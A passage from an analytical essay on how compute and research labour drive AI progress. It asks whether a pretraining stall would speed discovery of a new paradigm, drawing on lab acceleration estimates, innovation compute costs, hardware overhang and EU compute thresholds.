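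That point is strong if the improvements came from small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few changes that help more as training compute grows. Researchers could underrate such a change if they tested it only on small models, as in the crossing curves shown earlier.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He expects a maximum speed of at least 10 times today's, and probably more than 30, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better tests, shrink them, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise all the software. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. Finally, he notes that AI can improve by several routes, and it would be enough for one of them not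 to need much compute. One candidate is better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan. But such routes mostly get more out of existing models, and a successor paradigm would still need training runs to show that it works.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute hardly slows progress until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better algorithms alone could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year.

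His argument covers the case where labour is plentiful and compute is fixed, but a stall would give labs more compute. If he is right that clever researchers can manage with fewer tests, a lab with plenty of AI labour needs the chips freed by a stall less.

### Research agents add labour and use chips

The calculations so far started with compute and labour in balance, but AI agents can upset that balance by multiplying labour. The next table shows how much research effort a lab gains from another 10.6% of compute in three situations, again with equal weights.

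| Elasticity | Inputs in balance | After labour grows tenfold | After compute grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

Agents make extra compute almost twice as valuable if compute and research labour are complements, because there are then too few chips to test all the ideas, but less valuable if they are substitutes. The lab in the last column, which bought chips much faster than it gained researchers, would get almost nothing from a stall if the two are complements.

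But agents also run on chips. Their inference counts as experiment compute in the spending estimates, although in the formula it provides labour. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute, the elasticity is 1, and labour and compute have equal weights. Suppose also that agents can do everything a researcher does, and that matching the work of the human staff would take 60 units. The lab would maximise research effort by using 20 units for agents and 80 for experiments, but effort would be only 3% higher than with no agents.

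If agents need a tenth as much compute to run, 6 units are enough to match the staff's labour. The best split is then 47 units for agents and 53 for tests. The lab runs fewer tests than it did without agents, but it has almost nine times the labour, and its research effort is 2.2 times as high. Adding 10.6% more compute now raises research effort by 10%, compared with 5% without agents, because the lab can use the extra compute for labour as well as tests.

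Today's agents can't do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, distinguishes between agents becoming cheaper for tasks they already do and agents taking over tasks that only people could do. Because the tasks are complements in the model, the remaining human tasks still limit research if agents only become cheaper. The model deliberately leaves out experiment compute, which the paper notes could be a strong complement to labour.

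OpenAI's figures suggest that agents already use a noticeable amount of compute. In its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, four times the August figure. That would rent about 50 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each, but the actual number of chips is lower because list prices include a profit margin. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

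At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of R&D compute in the July week described earlier, more than the 9.6% that final runs used at OpenAI in 2024. A lab with similar shares could give agents all the compute it saved on final runs and run no additional experiments.

### OpenAI's measurements

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its researchers' agents succeed. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

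By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An hour of agent work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, so this doesn't mean that research labour had quadrupled. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so its agents mainly speed up the testing of ideas people have chosen.

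The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links this to the use of agents but notes that its available compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear from this figure whether labour or compute had been holding researchers back. In OpenAI's judgement, compute is a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

The August restriction on Astra is more informative. Researchers quickly found other uses for most of the chips, so the lab evidently wanted to do more runs than its chips allowed, though those runs were not necessarily likely to lead to discoveries.

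### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the results of research instead of its inputs. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and tracked the company's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

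Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. This is evidence against a tight compute limit, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company withheld most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

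Commentators have used the production function to estimate how much AI must be helping. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both algorithms and training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, research labour would have to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she suggests about ten times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, guesses that about 3.5 times the labour doubles the pace of R&D, which corresponds to a weight of 0.55 on labour.

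These figures describe researchers who do everything faster, including thinking and meetings. Anthropic's staff report similar gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median estimate of about four times the output, from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. Cotra cites more recent informal reports of about 12 times. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of all their work very unlikely.

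The calculations also assume that compute for experiments kept to its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. He models the pace of progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs double relative to trend, the pace doubles. The extra labour alone would raise it by 46% and the extra compute alone by 37%, and the remaining 17 percentage points come from increasing both together. By this estimate, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

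Tadepalli's objection is compatible with METR's finding, since training compute and R&D compute can grow at different rates. The objection also explains why outsiders can't infer the elasticity from the acceleration alone. If the inputs started in balance and compute stayed on trend, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap the speed-up in algorithms at twofold, so a threefold speed-up would rule out that elasticity. But a threefold speed-up would be possible at an elasticity of 0.5 if compute grew faster than trend. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know Anthropic's R&D compute and its researchers' true productivity over time.

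### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from October 2026, reports that the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

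This fits a lab where human labour is still the limit, because code that needs a person's attention nine times out of ten doesn't save much labour. It also fits a lab where the chips are fully used and faster coding only lengthens the queue. The explanation for Argon slightly favours compute as the limit, but Google DeepMind did not separate the effect of compute from that of the organisational changes. In November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, so the October report may already be out of date.

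### When a stall's compute would matter most

Extra compute would help most at a lab with many good ideas that take a lot of compute to test. Agents make that situation more likely if they supply ideas as well as code. In the worked example, a stall in 2024, when agents contributed little, would have been worth about 5% more research effort with equal weights on compute and labour, and less if labs were already short of people. The same 10.6% of compute was worth twice as much once agents were cheap and could do a researcher's whole job.

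A stall in the growth of the largest training runs could raise research effort much more if discovery depends on near-frontier experiments. While the largest runs grow as fast as the lab's total compute, the number of such experiments it can run stays constant. If the largest runs stop growing and research compute still quadruples in a year, the lab can run four times as many. With labour fixed and an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 0.5, research effort would rise to 1.6 times its previous level. With an elasticity near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, research effort would rise only in proportion to labour, so the full fourfold gain would require four times the labour.

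That larger gain requires training runs of every kind to stop growing. If a lab used its new chips for ever-larger reinforcement learning runs, experiments near the frontier scale would keep needing more compute. The gain also assumes that a new method needs tests about as large as the stalled pretraining runs. If small tests are enough, the lab could already run a great many of them, and the stall would add little beyond the 5% to 10% calculated here. METR estimates that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace of progress within a year without any stall.

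## How much compute it takes to find a new paradigm

How large a test of a new paradigm has to be depends on what the lab wants to learn from it, and there are three thresholds:

1. the compute that researchers need to come up with an idea
2. the compute that shows the idea works
3. the compute that shows it beats the established method at the scale of a flagship model

### AlexNet, the transformer and o1

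AlexNet is the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Ilya Sutskever, one of its three creators, later co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AlexNet was built on two GPUs (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). Training took five to six days. The idea required no new compute, because researchers had trained similar networks since the 1980s. The same small project crossed the other two thresholds when AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

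Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) calculated that training all the models for that paper, including ablations, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. One H100 at 30% utilisation could do the same amount of computation in 37 hours, for about $75 at $2 an hour. Sutskever remembers the transformer work using 8 to 64 GPUs, but says that even 64 would equal only about two of today's.

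Those experiments showed that transformers translated better than existing systems. It took much longer to show that they were the best basis for general language models. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at increasing levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. This took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 8,000 times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

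The idea behind o1 depended on large models from the start. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company began experimenting with test-time compute (letting a model compute for longer before it answers) in 2020, just after training GPT-3. OpenAI began developing reasoning seriously in 2021 and released o1-preview in September 2024.

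Sutskever says only that o1 was arguably "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". DeepSeek's demonstration of the approach, R1-Zero, took 101,000 chip-hours, or about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is 4% of the compute DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach could work, so OpenAI's search probably cost a lot more.

| | Having the idea | Showing that it works | Beating the established method at scale |
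|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No new compute | Two GPUs for under a week | The same project |
| Transformer | Unknown, probably little | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) |
| o1 | A large pretrained model to study | About 100,000 chip-hours plus a base model (R1-Zero) | Roughly $3 million plus the base models (final training of the o-series) |

### Sutskever's case for modest compute

Sutskever argues that research needs some compute, but not the most anyone has. He says chips are now so plentiful that it isn't obvious that proving an idea takes many more, and that a lab doing something different from its rivals doesn't have to match their scale to show that it is right. He accepts that building the best system takes more compute, especially when everyone uses the same method. He thinks good ideas have become scarce because scaling worked so well that every company started doing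 the same thing.

The three examples support his claim about the second threshold, with one reservation. R1-Zero took little compute only because DeepSeek had already trained a strong base model. A method that replaced pretraining could not start from such a model, so its first convincing test might take far more compute.

The third threshold is harder for Sutskever. Patel asked how SSI, without a frontier lab's compute, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that its competitors had more money but spent much of it on serving customers and developing products. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that big labs split this money among many kinds of work.

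He has a point, since OpenAI probably spent no more than $2 billion on the search for new methods in 2024. SSI could spend $1 billion a year on compute for three years if it used all the money it had raised. But this only shows that SSI has a lot of compute too, and doesn't answer Patel's question about how much a lab needs to pick the right idea.

### Hassabis's case for testing at scale

Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In an interview with Patel from the time of the first Gemini models, he said that a new invention is useful only if it scales, so researchers have to test many things at "some reasonable scale". He added that the more valuable ideas are those that fail at toy scale but work at a larger one. He later told the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in a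 transcript published by Versolexis, that an idea tested at too small a scale won't hold up in the main system. A lab with many researchers and many ideas therefore needs a lot of compute.

His first premise fits the transformer, which became valuable because it kept improving with scale. The claim about toy scale has less support. AlexNet comes closest to supporting it, because Sutskever says that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could run only demonstrations too small to convince anyone. But AlexNet, which finally convinced people, was trained on just two GPUs. Reasoning fits the claim for a different reason. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers only if the model sometimes finds them, so it has to start with a fairly capable model.

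History can't show how common such ideas are, because researchers usually drop an idea that fails a small test, and then nobody finds out how it would have done in a larger one.

Each man's view suits his company. Sutskever's lab has much less compute than its rivals, while Hassabis told Patel that Google expected to have the most compute of any research lab that year. They disagree less than it appears, because "reasonable scale" can be far smaller than a flagship model.

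Hassabis thinks a lab should make each generation of models at most about ten times larger than the last, because forecasts across several orders of magnitude sometimes fail. If a lab applied the same rule to a new method that looked good at 10²⁰ FLOP, it would run five tests, each ten times larger than the last, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, the five tests would cost about $21 million, with the last accounting for 90% of that. Stopping at 10²³ would cost about $210,000. A large lab could take hundreds of ideas that far, but it would have to be selective about which ones to test at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵.

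### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied a broader sample of 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much compute the original paper's experiments used. The dollar costs below again assume H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Approximate cost |
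|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $75 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation layer | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $260 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $200,000 |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $290,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $720,000 |

Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took the most compute of anything on the list. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, though testing them can still require a large cluster for a short time. Barnett's estimates for all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $2.8 million. This is less than half the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

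Barnett also estimated that limiting researchers to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have prevented them from developing about half of the innovations. A limit of eight H100s would have had about the same effect. He thinks these estimates overstate how much the limits would have hindered research, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

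The estimates leave out failed attempts, preliminary work and most of the later tests at larger scale. This omitted work could easily have cost more than the published experiments. But even if it cost 100 times as much, the total would be about $280 million over roughly a decade, or 6% of what OpenAI spent on experiment compute in 2024.

It is less clear whether newer ideas need larger tests. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP per innovation in 2028, which would cost about $1.9 million. This growth could mean that the easy discoveries are gone, as Hassabis's argument would suggest. But researchers with bigger clusters also run bigger experiments, and Barnett thinks this explains at least part of the growth.

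The sample is also limited as evidence about a successor paradigm, because the transformer is the only clear change of paradigm in it and nearly everything else improves models of the existing kind. Barnett left out post-training, so his figures also don't cover the work behind o1.

### Gains that grow with scale

A discovery can take little compute to make and still show its full value only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much compute various innovations save at different scales. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period on small models, they found less than a tenfold gain. Adding improvements reported in other papers, such as better data, brought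 the total to less than a hundredfold.

They then trained models of increasing size and found that most innovations save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The transformer was an exception. Their LSTM, a type of network that was standard before the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss that small models achieve easily, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

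Extending these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gave these gains:

| Change | Compute saved by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early form of the transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20.

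The exact multipliers are uncertain. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate their curves over several orders of magnitude, and Lourie and colleagues found such long extrapolations unreliable. Gundlach's team also had little published work to guide them in scaling LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers. Still, the two changes accounted for most of the gain even when the team varied the difference between the curves by 25% either way.

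This only partly supports Hassabis's argument. The transformer performed best even in the smallest tests, so a small lab would have noticed it but underestimated how good it was. Chinchilla fits his argument better. An earlier OpenAI study had recommended larger models and less data, partly because its test models were small. At the scales that study covered, the two recommendations are about equally efficient, but at larger scales Chinchilla's is clearly better. The experiments that corrected the mistake took about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer paper.

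Gundlach and colleagues warn that there may also be methods that do worse than today's at small scale and better at large scale. Whether a lab could afford to find one depends on how quickly it catches up as compute grows. In a hypothetical example, a new method is only a tenth as efficient as the current one at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it matches the current method at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in a run that costs $40,000. Tests at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, costing about $2,000 in total, would show the gap closing. If its relative efficiency improves by only 30% with each tenfold increase, it does so only at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in a run that costs $11 billion, so no lab would find it by testing the two methods at equal compute.

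Economists have begun to build this dependence on scale into their models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms then has little effect until training compute grows to match. Under this model, a lab could already have found a successor paradigm without being able to tell.

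### Whether labs would test alternatives

Managers decide which ideas get tested, and a stall in pretraining wouldn't necessarily make them more adventurous. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), a Financial Times report from February, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there have to apply to top executives for computing credits. According to people close to the company, those who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to validate their research.

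One of those who left was Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning. He said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He was interested in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him told Criddle that OpenAI's leaders had turned down his requests for more compute and staff. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly disagreed with his approach and considered the existing language-model architecture more promising.

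Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves. Two months earlier, in Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he had similarly said that more compute goes to exploration than to training "the actual artifact". He and Pachocki rank about 300 projects every one to two months to guide how they allocate compute.

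Both sides could be right. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 fits Chen's claim that final runs take less than half of the compute. But a long-term, foundational project can still aim to improve language models, and Chen didn't say how much compute goes to alternatives. The critics have their own bias, since people who lost out on resources are likely to think the process unfair. Pachocki may also have been right about Tworek's idea. Even so, the dispute shows that a successful senior researcher could fail to get the compute he wanted for an unconventional project while the company's total compute was growing very fast.

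If OpenAI had divided 1% of its 2024 experiment compute equally among 300 projects, each would have received $150,000 worth, about 2,000 times what the transformer paper's experiments would cost today. Researchers who got too little compute to validate an idea were therefore probably held back by their lab's priorities, at least if the idea needed tests of that size.

A stall would make scaling less attractive relative to speculative research. Sutskever says companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment, since they know that more data and compute will get them something, while telling researchers to "come up with something" has no guaranteed result.

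Labs might instead try to repair the method that had stalled. Chen said in the same podcast that after GPT-4.5 disappointed, OpenAI spent the second half of 2025 strengthening its pretraining. Competition also pushes labs toward what their rivals do well. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Google DeepMind engineer who says that Google usually responds to underperformance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". By August 2026 the lab's engineers were concentrating on coding, where Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead.

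Hassabis told Patel that about half of Google DeepMind's effort went to scaling and half to inventing new architectures and algorithms. He later told CMSWire that Google's large research staff let it pursue scaling and "blue sky" ideas "with maximum force". He didn't say either time how compute was divided. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he also said that commercial pressure now keeps labs from sharing research as openly as before. Albergotti concludes that the success of generative AI may delay whatever comes after it.

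### Whether there is a successor to find

McGrew doubts that there is a new paradigm left to find. He thinks that people looking back from 2035 will see three fundamental ideas behind advanced AI: transformer language models, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning. He expects much hard work on improving and scaling them, but no new idea as fundamental. His main evidence is that OpenAI's leaders could already see most of the path in 2020, including reasoning and models that operate a computer.

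This is a bold forecast to base on one lab's experience. OpenAI's plan worked partly because OpenAI and its rivals spent billions of dollars on it, and nobody knows what the same investment in something else would have produced. McGrew says he hopes he is wrong because that would be more fun. Hassabis told Stebbings there might be a 50% chance that something important is still missing, and mentioned continual learning, memory and long-term planning as unsolved problems. Even then, he expects new inventions to build on today's large models rather than replace them.

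If McGrew is right, extra experiments can't bring a successor paradigm sooner, because there won't be one. The experiments could still improve existing methods, which labs might find just as profitable.

### How much sooner extra experiments would bring a discovery

If there is a new paradigm to find, the benefit of extra compute depends on how large a convincing test has to be. The table starts from $2 billion, the most that OpenAI is likely to have spent on the search in 2024, and adds $240 million, half of what it spent on final training runs.

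| Size of a convincing test | Cost of one test | Tests for $2 billion | Extra tests for $240 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $19,000 | 107,000 | 13,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.9 million | 1,070 | 130 |
| 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about GPT-4o's size | $42 million | 48 | 6 |

If the tests were small, the lab would run out of different ideas long before it ran out of chips, so the extra 13,000 tests would be nearly worthless. Six more tests could matter if each were the size of GPT-4o. If every test had an independent 1% chance of success, the extra six would raise the chance of at least one success from 38% to 42%.

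The third premise, that more parallel experiments bring a successor paradigm sooner, is therefore probably true but weak. Extra compute does little for the first threshold, and in the known cases the second has taken little compute once a suitable base model existed. Extra compute helps mainly with the third threshold, when researchers have more promising methods than they have the compute to test at scale.

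As a rough calculation, suppose a search would otherwise take five years, compute and research labour have equal weights with an elasticity of 1, and a 1% increase in research effort speeds up the search by 0.7%. Ending OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have added at most 10.6% to the compute for experiments as a whole. Raising the search's compute by that percentage would bring the discovery forward by about two months. In the most favourable case considered earlier, where the search gets about two and a half times as much compute, the discovery would come about 16 months sooner. That case requires managers to put a large part of the freed chips into ideas they had previously declined to fund.

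## Scaling up a discovery with installed compute, and what legal limits count

A lab can have a hardware overhang even when all its chips are busy. If one experiment revealed a much better training method, the lab could stop most of its other experiments and use their chips for one large run.

### The largest run OpenAI could have done in 2024

OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 cost about ten times as much as that year's final training runs, but the company could not have trained a model ten times as large. A training run lasts months, not a year. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $390 million and trained for about 122 days. Over that many days, Epoch AI's annual figure implies average R&D compute spending of:

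$5 billion × 122 ÷ 365 = $1.67 billion

A run of the same length that used all of this would have been 4.3 times as large as GPT-4.5. The multiple would be 8.1 if GPT-4.5 cost $205 million and 2.2 if it cost $750 million, the ends of the range worked out earlier.

Counting chips gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 209,000 H100-equivalents in mid-July 2024, if its fleet grew at a steady rate. If R&D's share of the chips matched its share of the spending, R&D had about 154,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4 times the 63,000 in the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5.

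Even the higher multiple is modest. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a third of the hundredfold step between early GPT generations.

The overhang is much larger when measured against the last test of the new method. GPT-4.5 took roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if utilisation was 30%, which is a guess, so the largest possible run was about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A lab that had tried its discovery only at 10²² FLOP could therefore scale it up 85,000-fold on chips it already had. Intermediate tests at 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 154,000 H100s for about four weeks in total, and staff would probably need longer than that to understand the results.

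### What would make the run smaller or larger

| Compute available for the run | Size relative to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| All R&D compute, by spending | 4.3 |
| All R&D compute, by number of chips | 2.4 |
| Half of R&D compute, by spending | 2.1 |
| All R&D compute and all serving, by spending | 5.8 |
| All R&D compute after a year of fourfold growth | 17 |
| Half of R&D compute after a year of fourfold growth | 8.6 |

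The first difficulty is that a lab's chips are spread across many sites. Suppose a lab trains a trillion-parameter model at two sites, which exchange a 16-bit correction for each parameter after every training step. Each exchange sends 16 terabits in each direction, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second. If each step takes 20 seconds to compute and the chips wait for the exchange, they are idle 44% of the time. Labs can shorten the wait by compressing the corrections, exchanging them less often or computing during the transfer. Distance slows reinforcement learning less, because distant chips can generate attempts and send back mostly text. A new method that resembled reinforcement learning would therefore suit scattered clusters better than one that resembled pretraining.

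A lab also can't stop all its experiments. It would be unlikely to drop safety work or AI-driven research while it scaled up an unfamiliar method, and it would need more chips for tuning and derisking runs. Some of its older chips might be too slow to be worth including, since a synchronised run can go only as fast as its slowest chips.

A lab could also scale up a discovery with the compute it uses to serve its models. Redirecting the compute behind the $1.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on inference in 2024 would have raised the multiple from 4.3 to 5.8, but only if the company had shut down ChatGPT for four months. A partial cut to serving is more realistic. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and OpenAI could not have reassigned those chips without Microsoft's agreement.

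Growth during a stall has the largest effect. If a lab's compute quadruples while its largest run stays the same size, the possible jump over its last flagship also quadruples. This fourfold increase is the only part of the overhang that the stall creates. The factor of 4.3 is available at any time, because a lab could always stop its experiments and train something bigger. Labs normally don't, because they would lose the experiments that improve the next model. A valuable enough discovery could lead a lab to do it if the lab feared that a rival would scale up the discovery first.

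### Gradual progress or a jump

Wide experimentation could make progress smoother. A lab that tests many ideas finds weak versions of a new method before strong ones, and it can use each improvement as it arrives. Customers, safety researchers and governments then see several small steps. On this view, a sudden jump is most likely when few people are searching for new methods, because nobody has found the partial successes earlier.

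The opposite argument is that experiments make progress more sudden, because labs that run them already have the many chips and trained staff needed to scale up a good result within months. Labs also tend to save improvements for the next flagship model. If a lab combines ten changes that each make training 1.3 times as efficient, the public sees training become almost 14 times as efficient between two releases, instead of ten small gains.

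The arrival of reasoning models offers some evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how four OpenAI models score on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, next to their pretraining loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
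| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A much larger pretraining run, OpenAI's most expensive, raised the score by 10 points over GPT-4o. The first full reasoning model raised it by 15.5, and the next one by another 6.5. The gains from the new method therefore came in steps, but the first was larger than the gain from the pretraining run. The scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses, rose more evenly, from 130 to 133 to 140.

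After OpenAI's pause in pretraining, its loss figures improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model is further ahead still, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figures had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Capabilities kept rising through post-training during that time, so they did not stay flat and then leap. The shape of the loss curve may be partly an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, raised that concern, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to measure on.

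This history suggests that progress is gradual when a new method builds on existing models, as reasoning did. It is a poor guide to a method that replaces pretraining, because a lab could not add such a method to an existing model. The lab would have to train a new flagship from scratch, and the public might see nothing until that model was released. The jump in capability would be largest if the method's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did.

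A legal cap on pretraining raises a similar concern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's view that labs could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train, then apply everything they had learned at once when governments lifted it. Unlike a single long moratorium, small increases in the permitted size would limit that jump.

### What the EU and California count

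Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which models or companies have extra duties, but they don't cap training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this seemed sensible because large pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy that regulators can track, and because scaling laws roughly predict what a run will produce. Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss these thresholds often mean the final training run. Most of a lab's R&D compute may therefore fall outside them.

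The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

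In the EU, compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's test is whether the compute contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters. Synthetic data will rarely push a model over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model of that size would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10²⁵.

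Experiments mostly don't count, because they don't update the released model's parameters. On this test, a failed run should count only if the lab resumes training from one of its checkpoints. The recital's broad wording could support the argument that ablations also help enhance the model, but the Commission's narrower test is easier to apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

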